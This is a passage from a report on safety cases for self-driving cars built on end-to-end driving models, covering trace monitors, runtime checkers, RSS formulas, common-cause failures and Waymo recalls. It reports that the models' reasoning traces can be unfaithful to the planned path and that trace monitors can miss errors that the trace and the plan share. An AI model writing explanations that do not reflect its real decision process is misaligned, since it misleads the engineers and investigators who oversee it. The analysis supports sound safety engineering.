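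When the monitor waited for two alarms in a row, the share of correct alarms rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. These results are for Qwen's small model on the 92 pairs that had enough history.

An alarm also doesn't mean the path is dangerous. With Opus, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Braking hard at every alarm would cause new hazards, so the automaker would need a milder response, such as saving the recording for engineers. Yu and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded plans and did not test whether acting on alarms makes driving safer.

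### What training does to the reasons

Training a model to drive can weaken its causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about real street scenes to test whether models can identify which objects affect the car. A green light, for example, is the reason the car can proceed. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb doesn't affect the car yet but would after stepping out, and a van parked off to the side has no effect.

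They then compared driving models with the general-purpose models from which developers had built them:

| Driving model | Score | General model it came from | Score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 63.76% | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.04% | −2.3 |
| RecogDrive | 54.25% | InternVL | 62.91% | −8.7 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.87% | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.04% | −11.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.86% | Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.56% | −33.7 |

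Alpamayo 1.5 scored below the roughly 46% expected from guessing. Part of the reason may be the format, since the researchers counted any answer their software couldn't read as wrong, and Alpamayo usually outputs a one-sentence explanation and a path. The researchers also suggest that Alpamayo's reward for agreement between trace and path may have taught it to write only the kinds of reasons that fit ordinary driving. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, and it lost much less. The reward explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has tested it by retraining Alpamayo with a different reward.

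Alpamayo 1.5 ranked eleventh of the 13 models on the questions but fourth at predicting the driver's actual path. Across all the models, the two abilities were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. An automaker therefore can't use good driving scores as evidence that a model understands the scene, or the reverse.

Foutter and colleagues, who include NVIDIA's Marco Pavone, found a similar mismatch between the quality of reasoning traces and the quality of planned paths in the Alpamayo family. They used 200 driving samples to compare versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each trace fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its trace was no better, or was worse.

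They then tried to train for better reasons directly. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it plans the path. For each pair of steps *u* and *v* that should agree, *R* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The consistency of the whole trace is the product over five pairs:

F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

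One broken link makes *F* zero, so a trace fails if the model describes a clear lane and then justifies braking by an obstacle in it, even if the car brakes correctly. The group trained a second model, Pinocchio, to estimate these links and used its scores as a reward. The resulting model scored 4% higher on their faithfulness measure than models trained with existing methods for aligning reasons and actions, and 18% higher than models trained on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times as well to rare scenes that the group had created by editing images.

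A high *F* doesn't prove that the trace caused the path, as Foutter and colleagues point out, because a model could write a consistent trace and calculate its path some other way. Under their strict definition of faithfulness, everything relevant in the scene must affect the path only through the trace. Alpamayo's design doesn't ensure this, because the action expert can also use the processed images. A car that met the definition with one-sentence traces would probably drive badly, because "nudge left for the parked van" doesn't specify how far the van sticks out. It is more realistic to expect the trace to determine the decision and the images to supply the geometry. Tang and colleagues likewise recommend checking whether changing the reason changes the type of manoeuvre, rather than every point on the path.

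### What a trace can support in each use

In a design review, traces are useful for finding problems but are weak evidence that a model is sound. Engineers can search thousands of recordings for traces that mention absent objects or change when the image gets slightly worse. Alpamayo 1's paths moved 5.3 times as far when its traces changed in this way. To support a claim that the car slows because of pedestrians, the automaker should remove the pedestrian from the images and check that the path changes, which the KAIST group's edited images show is feasible. The hazard analysis must also include false traces as a possible cause of accidents, because a model that wrongly writes that the road is clear may drive at a pedestrian it would otherwise have avoided.

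In monitoring, a mismatch between the trace and the planned path can justify a closer look at the plan, but a match is very weak evidence that the plan is safe. The same network writes the trace and processes the images used to plan the path. If it misses a cyclist, it can write that the lane is clear and plan to drive straight on, and the two will match. The automaker therefore can't count a trace monitor as the independent layer that its fourth premise requires. With Alpamayo 2 Edge, the monitor would also have no trace to check during much of routine driving.

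After a crash, the recorded trace gives investigators a hypothesis to test. Suppose the car hit a cyclist after the model wrote that the lane was clear. If the car's logs allow a replay, investigators can run it with several paraphrases of that sentence, and then with a corrected sentence about slowing for the cyclist. If the car brakes only with the corrected sentence, the false trace probably contributed to the crash. If it still doesn't brake, the fault is more likely in how the model processed the images or planned the path. Investigators should repeat the test with other seeds and with the plans from the preceding seconds, because one plan covers only a moment of the drive. Without a replay, they shouldn't report the trace as the reason for what the car did, because it only records what the model wrote.

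These judgements rest mainly on tests of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The example automaker's model was distilled from Alpamayo 2 Super, and the link between its traces and its paths may be stronger, weaker or absent. The automaker would have to repeat the replacement test on its own model before using the traces in any of these roles.

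## Independent checks on the model's driving plan

The fourth premise of the example safety case is that an independent layer catches the errors that remain in the driving model's plans. A trace monitor can't do this, so the automaker needs a runtime checker, a separate component that compares each plan with its own view of the road and can override the plan.

### Planner, checker and fallback

Engineers used this arrangement long before driving models existed. In the Simplex architecture, which *Savvy* (2024) describes, a complex controller and a simpler, high-assurance one run in parallel. The complex one stays in control until a supervisor detects a safety risk and switches control to the simple one. In the example car, the driving model proposes a path several times a second. The checker can accept the path, limit it (for example, by capping the speed) or replace it with a fallback, such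 as braking in the lane.

A checker doesn't have to drive well to catch unsafe plans. To cross a busy junction, the driving model has to choose one path out of thousands, while the checker only has to work out whether that path stays on the road and leaves room to stop. In simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a learned planner, which reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. The layer intervened mainly when the planned path left the drivable surface or conflicted with the predicted path of another road user. The layer also made the car more hesitant, increasing cases of overly passive driving by 29.5%.

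At Level 2 the checker can be very simple. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW developed its first Level 3 system and contrasts it with ordinary lane keeping. A violent turn of the steering wheel would overpower the driver, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no cameras. The driver can correct a gentler drift, so one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. At Level 4 nobody corrects the drift, so the checker has to know where the lane is, and the example automaker can't reuse its Level 2 checker.

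### Dividing a safety requirement

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two parts and develop each to a lower level than the whole would need, which the standard calls decomposition. Two parts at level B can together meet a level D requirement. The standard also allows one part to be developed to level D while the other gets only ordinary quality management (QM). That split would be very attractive to an automaker using a downloaded model, because only the checker would have to meet level D and nobody would have to show how NVIDIA developed the model.

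The standard sets two conditions: the parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues found that learned perception fails the second condition. For example, a car may be required to avoid a vehicle partly blocking its lane. A neural network that tracks objects by radar will occasionally miss one, however carefully engineers built it, so nobody can claim that it meets this requirement alone. In BMW's worked example, three sensor channels back each other up, yet each keeps the integrity level of the original requirement.

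A QM rating also wouldn't exempt the driving model from the SOTIF analysis, as Abbaspour and colleagues showed with their hands-free driving example. Two layers can therefore make the car much safer without reducing the work that the automaker has to do on each. Werling and colleagues think a numerical analysis of faults and performance limits together could justify reducing that work, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind the analysis.

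### What a checker can verify

| Check | What the checker has to know | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Where other road users are and how fast they move | A wrong speed gives a wrong safe distance |
| Speed | The limit, the bend ahead and the road's grip | Grip is hard to judge before the car brakes |
| Free space | Where the road ends and what is standing on it | A clear path may still be illegal |
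| Vehicle limits | How sharply the car can steer and brake | A feasible path can still lead into a wall |
| Traffic rules | Signs, signals and who has priority | The checker has to recognise the sign |
| ODD | The car's location and the weather | One faulty sensor can misjudge both |

Distance checks have the best-developed theory. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five rules of careful driving mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given. It must also be careful where visibility is limited and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

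For the first rule, RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case speeds up at rate *a* meanwhile. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at up to *B*. If the rear car is travelling at *v* and the front car at *w*, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

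or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². These values are only for illustration.

d ≈ 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 23 m

If the gap shrinks below 23 m, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and the formula leaves enough room to stop from that moment.

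The values trade caution against traffic flow. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 35 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these numbers, because they define what one driver may assume about another.

The proof also assumes the sensors' measurements are correct. If the front car is doing 30 km/h but the sensors measure 50 km/h, the checker accepts a gap of 23 m when the safe gap is 31 m. Alpamayo doesn't output these measurements, so the automaker has to build or buy a second perception system to supply them.

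### Designs in production cars

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One channel combines data from all the sensors and does the normal driving. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version of the safety layer, in which radar, camera and lidar each track objects separately and check the distance to them. If two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot make the car miss a real obstacle or brake for an imaginary one. The actual system is slightly more complicated and switches to a safe fallback path when at least two of the checks fail.

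Their arithmetic shows why engineers like voting. Suppose the three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues put the chances of a miss at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or 100 times as many.

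NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA has two parallel stacks. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving and a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. During a ride in the car with Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post, Ali Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, gave the example of a junction where a sign forbids turning right on red. The AI stack may detect a gap and propose the turn, and the classical stack blocks it. The car has cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but apparently no lidar. The driving system is Level 2, so the driver is a further check on both stacks.

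Halos, NVIDIA's wider safety system, supplies the guardrails. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its in-car part as rule-based functions with defined limits, including automatic emergency braking, which automakers can combine with Alpamayo models. The underlying operating system complies with ISO 26262 at level D, which is good evidence that a software crash won't affect the brakes, but not that the rules catch bad plans. A safety case needs the share of dangerous plans that the classical stack misses, and NVIDIA's descriptions of the two stacks don't give it. The download doesn't include this layer, and Se cites NVIDIA's disclaimer that the open model lacks redundant safety mechanisms.

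Mobileye gives the learned end-to-end model a much smaller role. It builds one perception system from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar, and applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to the driving decisions. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz accept a network that goes straight from images to controls only as an extra, less reliable backup. They argue that feeding every sensor into one network wastes the redundancy, because the network learns to use the easy sensors first and is slow to use the difficult one. Their proof uses a very simple artificial problem, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the alternative.

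Voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. Three systems that propose three different paths have no majority, so Mobileye uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The car follows the primary's path if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise takes the fallback's. Suppose each of the three is wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The car goes wrong if the primary errs and the guardian accepts, if the primary errs and the fallback does too, or if the guardian rejects a good path and the fallback errs:

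ε² + (1 − ε)ε² + (1 − ε)ε² ≈ 3ε²

With *ε* at one in 1,000, that is three in a million, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. This approach requires a second complete driving system as the fallback.

### When both layers fail together

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only for independent failures. Suppose the example automaker's driving model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one such error in 1,000. The car should then do something dangerous once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that a share *β* of the model's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as glare in a camera that both use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The combined rate becomes

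10⁻⁴ × (β + (1 − β) × 0.001) per hour

| Share of errors with a common cause | Hours between dangerous failures | Fleet of 10,000 cars, an hour a day each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | One in 1,000 days |
| 0.1% | 5 million | One in 500 days |
| 1% | 910,000 | One in 91 days |
| 5% | 196,000 | One in 20 days |

At 5%, the result is about 51 times worse than the simple product. A checker that missed one independent error in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 would improve the rate in the last row by less than 2%.

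Shared sensors can cause the driving model and its checker to fail together. A checker that uses the driving model's cameras loses the cyclist in the same low sun. Different sensors help, but Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. If both sensors missed the pedestrian for this reason in one encounter in 10,000, BMW's illustrative voting system would fail about ten times as often as calculated. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 recorded encounters would include no such case and so would not reveal the problem. Weather can also weaken several safety measures at once. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

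*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several architectures in simulation. Two-channel designs had more collisions when both channels shared a flaw in their picture of the surroundings. A third channel helped, despite its own limitations.

Two networks that share no sensors can still share errors through their training data, as when Alpamayo 2 Super labels the data for both the driving model and the radar classifier. In BMW's example, engineers train the radar, lidar and camera networks on separately collected data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further and backs up its AI perception with simpler, non-AI algorithms. Training errors can't affect these algorithms, though poor sensor data still can.

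A subtler problem arises when the same company develops both the model and its checker. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" that NVIDIA also develops, and an NVIDIA laboratory inspects how partners integrate the safety elements. The software may be properly separate, and outside bodies have assessed parts of it. But if the company's engineers all assume that nobody cycles against traffic in a bus lane, both layers can contain that assumption. An automaker that downloads the model can buy a checker from another company. It can also run the model on thousands of difficult scenes and send every dangerous plan to the checker's supplier for testing. A closed planner's licence might not allow this.

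### Plans that a checker handles badly

Suppose temporary signs at roadworks have made a street one-way, and the driving model misses them and plans to drive the wrong way. The street is empty, so the plan passes every check on distance, speed and free space. To reject the plan, the checker would need to know the temporary rule, which a map from last month doesn't contain. A distance check would react only when a van came round a bend towards the car. At 30 km/h each, with the response and braking values used above, the two vehicles need about 31 m between them to stop. If the bend hides the van until it is 25 m away, the check comes too late. Sign recognition in the checker would help, but it is another learned component that can fail in its own ways. Until the checker has it, the safety case has to assign this hazard to the driving model alone.

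A checker can also cause crashes by braking for obstacles that aren't there. Suppose a checker that runs ten times a second falsely detects an obstacle once in a million checks. Each car then brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, has 360 false alarms a day. Carmakers have had to recall cars for unnecessary braking. In *The Safety Shell*, RSS interventions braked at 8 m/s². A car braking that hard from 50 km/h stops in 12 m. If a driver following 15 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 39 km/h.

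The checker could start gently, braking at 3 m/s² for one second while another sensor confirms the obstacle. A false alarm would then slow the car by 11 km/h. If the obstacle is real, the car needs 20 m to stop instead of 12, so the gentle start is acceptable only when the obstacle is more than 20 m away. BMW's engineers face a similar trade-off. They filter out brief sensor readings to prevent false braking, which delays the response to real obstacles. Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. An automaker that counts only the crashes its checker prevents would overlook this hazard.

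Stopping can also be dangerous. If the checker rejects a plan just as the car reaches a level crossing at 30 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² stops the car after about 9 m, quite possibly on the rails. Steiner argues in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that self-driving cars have to be fail-operational, or able to keep working after a failure. For Level 4, NVIDIA's reference design has two in-car computers, so the second can take over if the first breaks down. But if both run the same model, the second will make the same bad plan.

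A minimal risk manoeuvre is the action that brings a car to a reasonably safe state when it can't continue normally. In a slow motorway jam, stopping in the lane may be good enough. City driving needs more options, for example when a car would otherwise stop on a rail crossing. The checker could store the last path it accepted, which at 30 km/h would reach about 53 m ahead and clear the crossing, though somebody may have stepped onto that path since. It is safer to check for free space beyond the rails before letting the car onto them. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the problem. Werling and colleagues describe a car that loses steering control on a slippery road and tries to stop as its fallback, but can't brake properly because the road is slippery.

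Werling and colleagues suggest that, after launch, a team analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and switch the system off wherever unexpected clusters appear. If a cluster appeared at one level crossing, the example automaker would remove that crossing from the ODD.

### How much the checker leaves to prove

Supporters of this design argue that a checker greatly reduces what anyone has to prove about a downloaded model. Under the 3/*n* rule, an automaker would need 30 million hours without a failure to show directly that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours. That would take a hundred test cars 34 years of driving day and night. Showing that the driving model errs less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours, or about two weeks with the same cars. The automaker then gives the checker 3,000 dangerous plans. If the checker catches them all, it probably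 misses fewer than one in 1,000. When the automaker retrains the model, it can keep the tests of the checker's own sensors and rules.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) give another reason for such rules in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. They argue that matching the human crash rate isn't enough, because a self-driving car should also avoid unreasonable risks. A distance rule forbids one kind of recklessness, however low the car's average crash rate is.

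The saving in test time comes entirely from testing the two layers separately. If engineers invent the 3,000 dangerous plans, the test can miss failures that the model and the checker have in common. Waiting for 3,000 real errors, at one per 10,000 hours, would take 30 million hours, the same as without a checker. A smaller test on real errors is feasible. If the checker catches all of 60 real errors, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, even counting failures with a cause common to both layers. Combined with the model's own error rate, that supports a claim of one dangerous failure in 200,000 hours, which is 20 times better than the model alone but 50 times worse than the target. Engineers can find errors faster in simulation or in recordings of difficult scenes, provided that those errors resemble the ones on the road.

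Errors that the checker was never designed to catch have the same effect as a common cause. If 40% of the model's dangerous errors involve traffic rules or right of way and the checker covers only distance and space, the car still fails at least once in 25,000 hours. The automaker should therefore sort the model's known errors by whether the checker could catch them before it multiplies the failure rates of the model and the checker.

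Critics of extending the checker's coverage object that a checker able to judge every scene would itself be a driver, because it would have to read temporary signs, understand a police officer's gestures and predict whether a child will step out. *Savvy* notes that even the supervisor's decision to take over is complex, because it trades safety against performance. Some questions also cannot be settled by sensor measurements. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but would block traffic.

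The objection holds for a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one. Checking that a path keeps 23 m from the car ahead is much easier than choosing the path, and a path that comes too close can kill someone. Once the example automaker has tested a radar check on the model's real errors, it can reasonably rely on that check to guard against running into vehicles. For the one-way street, it still has to rely on what it knows about the driving model and on how well its tests cover the city.

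## What recalls of driving software show

The fifth premise of the example safety case is that the automaker finds failures in service and fixes them in time. Recall records are a good public test of this, because US law requires manufacturers to describe what went wrong, when they found out and what they did about it. Waymo alone has filed eight recalls of its driving software since the start of 2024. In two of them, the cars failed in much the same way again after the company installed a fix.

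### What counts as a safety defect

US law defines a defect as a fault in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A defect is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, even if that number is not large. NHTSA's 2016 guidance applies the law to software, including software for automated driving.

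Every driving model has weaknesses that engineers call functional insufficiencies. Poor vision in dense fog, for example, may create no unreasonable risk if the feature does not operate in fog, but it could be a safety defect if the car continues at 50 km/h.

Some crashes are unavoidable, so a crash doesn't prove that a vehicle has a defect. A vehicle can also have a defect before it causes a crash. For example, Waymo recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses, although none had hit anyone while doing so.

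A software update that fixes a safety defect requires a recall, even if the company has already installed it. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it had developed a fix for the school bus problem and, if so, whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished installing a fix a week earlier, and decided on a recall eight days after the email. The gap between fix and recall was longer for an earlier fault that made its cars hit gates and chains. According to Recalldex's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, every car had the new software by 26 December 2024, but Waymo didn't file the recall until May 2025.

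### How a recall runs

Some recalls begin inside the manufacturer and others with NHTSA. The agency usually opens a preliminary evaluation and may follow it with a more detailed engineering analysis. It can then ask for a recall and order one if the manufacturer refuses, though most manufacturers file a recall before NHTSA orders it.

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, the report gives the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, a chronology and the remedy. The manufacturer then notifies owners, normally within 60 days, and repairs the vehicles for free. It must also send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025).

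A manufacturer can file a recall before it has a permanent fix. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted a recall while Waymo was still developing a permanent fix, and asked for an amended report later.

These duties also apply when the manufacturer sends the remedy over the air. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no owners to notify and can install new software when it likes, but it doesn't always do so remotely. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) reports that engineers installed one fix in person at the company's depot. The example automaker sells its cars, so some will be in underground garages without a signal when it sends an update, and some owners will postpone installing it.

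If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy was adequate.

### Thirteen recalls

| Recall | What triggered it | Vehicles | From first known event to remedy | Did the problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2023 | Full Self-Driving Beta could roll through stop signs or go straight on from a turning lane | 362,758 | Unclear | NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations in October 2025 |
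| Cruise, November 2023 | A car pulled over after a collision with a pedestrian trapped underneath | 950 | 36 days to the recall, with the fleet already off the road | Driverless service never resumed |
| Tesla, December 2023 | Autosteer did too little to keep drivers attentive | 2,031,220 | Nearly six years from the first crash in NHTSA's inquiry | NHTSA found later crashes and opened a recall query in April 2024 |
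| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars misjudged the path of a pickup being towed at an angle | 444 | 32 days | No repeat recall |
| Waymo, June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | 672 | 14 days to the new map | No repeat recall |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Cars hit gates and chains | 1,212 | About two years | No repeat recall |
| Xiaomi SU7, September 2025 | Motorway assistance could fail to recognise or handle extreme situations | 116,887 | About six months from a fatal crash to the recall | Not known |
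| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 56 days | Yes |
| Zoox, December 2025 | Cars crossed the centre line or blocked crossings near junctions | 332 | About four months | Not known |
| Waymo, May 2026 | A car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road | 3,791 | Same day for new limits on where cars could drive | No permanent fix when filed |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Cars entered motorway construction zones | 3,871 | 79 days | Yes |
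| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | At most 47 days to a nationwide motorway halt | No permanent fix by 30 November |
| Waymo, November 2026 | A car stopped obeying an officer who was briefly hidden from view | 4,488 | Not known; fixed before the recall | Too early to judge |

The times are only roughly comparable, because a first known event is the first that somebody noticed and connected with the defect. For Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, that event comes from an NHTSA investigation into 16 collisions from December 2022 onwards, which CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles*. For Tesla's Autosteer, it is a crash in January 2018, years before NHTSA identified the defect.

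Several of the triggers are combinations of conditions. Self Drive News' *Waymo's ADS software recall* lists four conditions that led to the crash into a utility pole. The pole stood inside the road boundary with no hard kerb on the map, the software gave it a low "damage score", it was in the path of a car pulling over, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Before the crash, testers probably wouldn't have seen an alley without a kerb as a separate test case.

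China's market regulator described the Xiaomi defect as insufficient recognition, warning or handling in extreme situations. Under ISO 21448, this would be a functional insufficiency. The regulator still treated it as grounds for a recall, and Xiaomi fixed it with a software update.

How fast a repair has to be depends on the danger and on how much the cars drive. If a fault causes *r* dangerous errors per kilometre, the fleet covers *d* kilometres a day, and the remedy takes *T* days, the expected number of errors before the fix is

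N = r × d × T

The example automaker's 10,000 cars cover about 300,000 km a day. If a fault causes one dangerous error per 10 million km, the cars would make about 1.7 such errors during a 56-day repair and about 22 during a two-year repair. The safety case therefore needs a repair deadline for each severity of fault, and a way to restrict the feature when engineers expect to miss the deadline.

Restricting where and when a car drives itself is much faster than repairing its software. On the day of the flood, Waymo barred its cars from places and weather with a high risk of deep water on fast roads, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The example automaker could do the same by remotely removing a street or a weather condition from its ODD. At Level 4, however, removing rain may take away a feature that customers paid for.

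### How the school bus failure arose

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The software had a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road.

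| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to file a recall |

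Waymo took 38 days to notice the pattern, find the cause and prepare a fix. Once it had decided to send out the fix, reaching the last car took another 18 days. Its engineers had the advantage of knowing what they had changed in August and of having designed the features that conflicted. An automaker with a distilled model would see only that some cars drove on too early. It would have to work out which examples to add to the training data, then retrain and retest the network.

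Waymo's monitoring caught the first known event, but outsiders played a large part in the investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report from Atlanta as the reason for opening the investigation. In Austin, all 519 of the school district's buses had cameras to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News. Few other driving errors have cameras dedicated to catching them. If a car ignores a temporary speed limit on an empty street, probably nobody reports it, and a model that missed the sign can't flag the error.

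### Could Waymo have found the trigger earlier?

A check on paper might have revealed the conflict even before the August release. Engineers could have listed every kind of vehicle the car should make way for and every situation in which it must stay where it is. School buses belong on both lists, so anyone comparing the lists would have asked which rule took priority and could have put the answer into the requirements.

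Targeted simulation could have found it too. If the new software drove on in 1% of its encounters with stopped buses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 independent runs would have been

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But each simulated run would have had to continue until the bus put its stop arm away. A test that ended when the car stopped would have been recorded as a pass, because in many of the real events the car slowed down or stopped first. The simulation would also have needed realistic traffic around the bus, since the fault depended on how the software predicted other vehicles would move.

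Ordinary test driving was much less likely to reveal the problem. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault before it finished installing the fix. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 18 million over the nine weeks from mid-September, which works out to about one citation per 1.5 million miles. Some events led to no citation, so events were more frequent than that, but a small test fleet could still have driven for months without one.

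Engineers could therefore have found the trigger with methods they already had. This is easier to say afterwards, because a driving system contains many pairs of rules that could conflict, and engineers have to decide which to examine. The paper check would also do little for a model like Alpamayo, which has no separate list of priority vehicles, so the example automaker would depend on the simulated buses.

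### Did the first fix work?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its software updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Austin's school district disagreed. In a letter quoted by GovTech, it wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

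The best-documented failure after the fix had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

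The November update had dealt with cars that moved off to avoid obstructing someone. It couldn't prevent a mistake by a remote assistant, who in this case was supposed to help the car avoid one. The update may have worked as its engineers intended and still left the hazard in place. If the example automaker plans to use remote assistants at Level 4, its hazard analysis should cover their errors as well as the model's.

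The problem continued into spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a car passed another Austin bus on 25 March while children were getting on. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA withheld the total from its public filing, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

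The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the later period was longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in 30 school weeks afterwards. The weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 2, and the rate per mile would have fallen by a larger proportion if the fleet had grown. Outsiders can't do this calculation without the real total, but they can conclude that the recall didn't eliminate the behaviour. The safety researcher Phil Koopman takes the same view in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

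### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's problems on motorways followed a similar course. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

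Waymo restricted motorway driving again and updated the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Motorway trips resumed on 25 June, and the last car received the update four days later.

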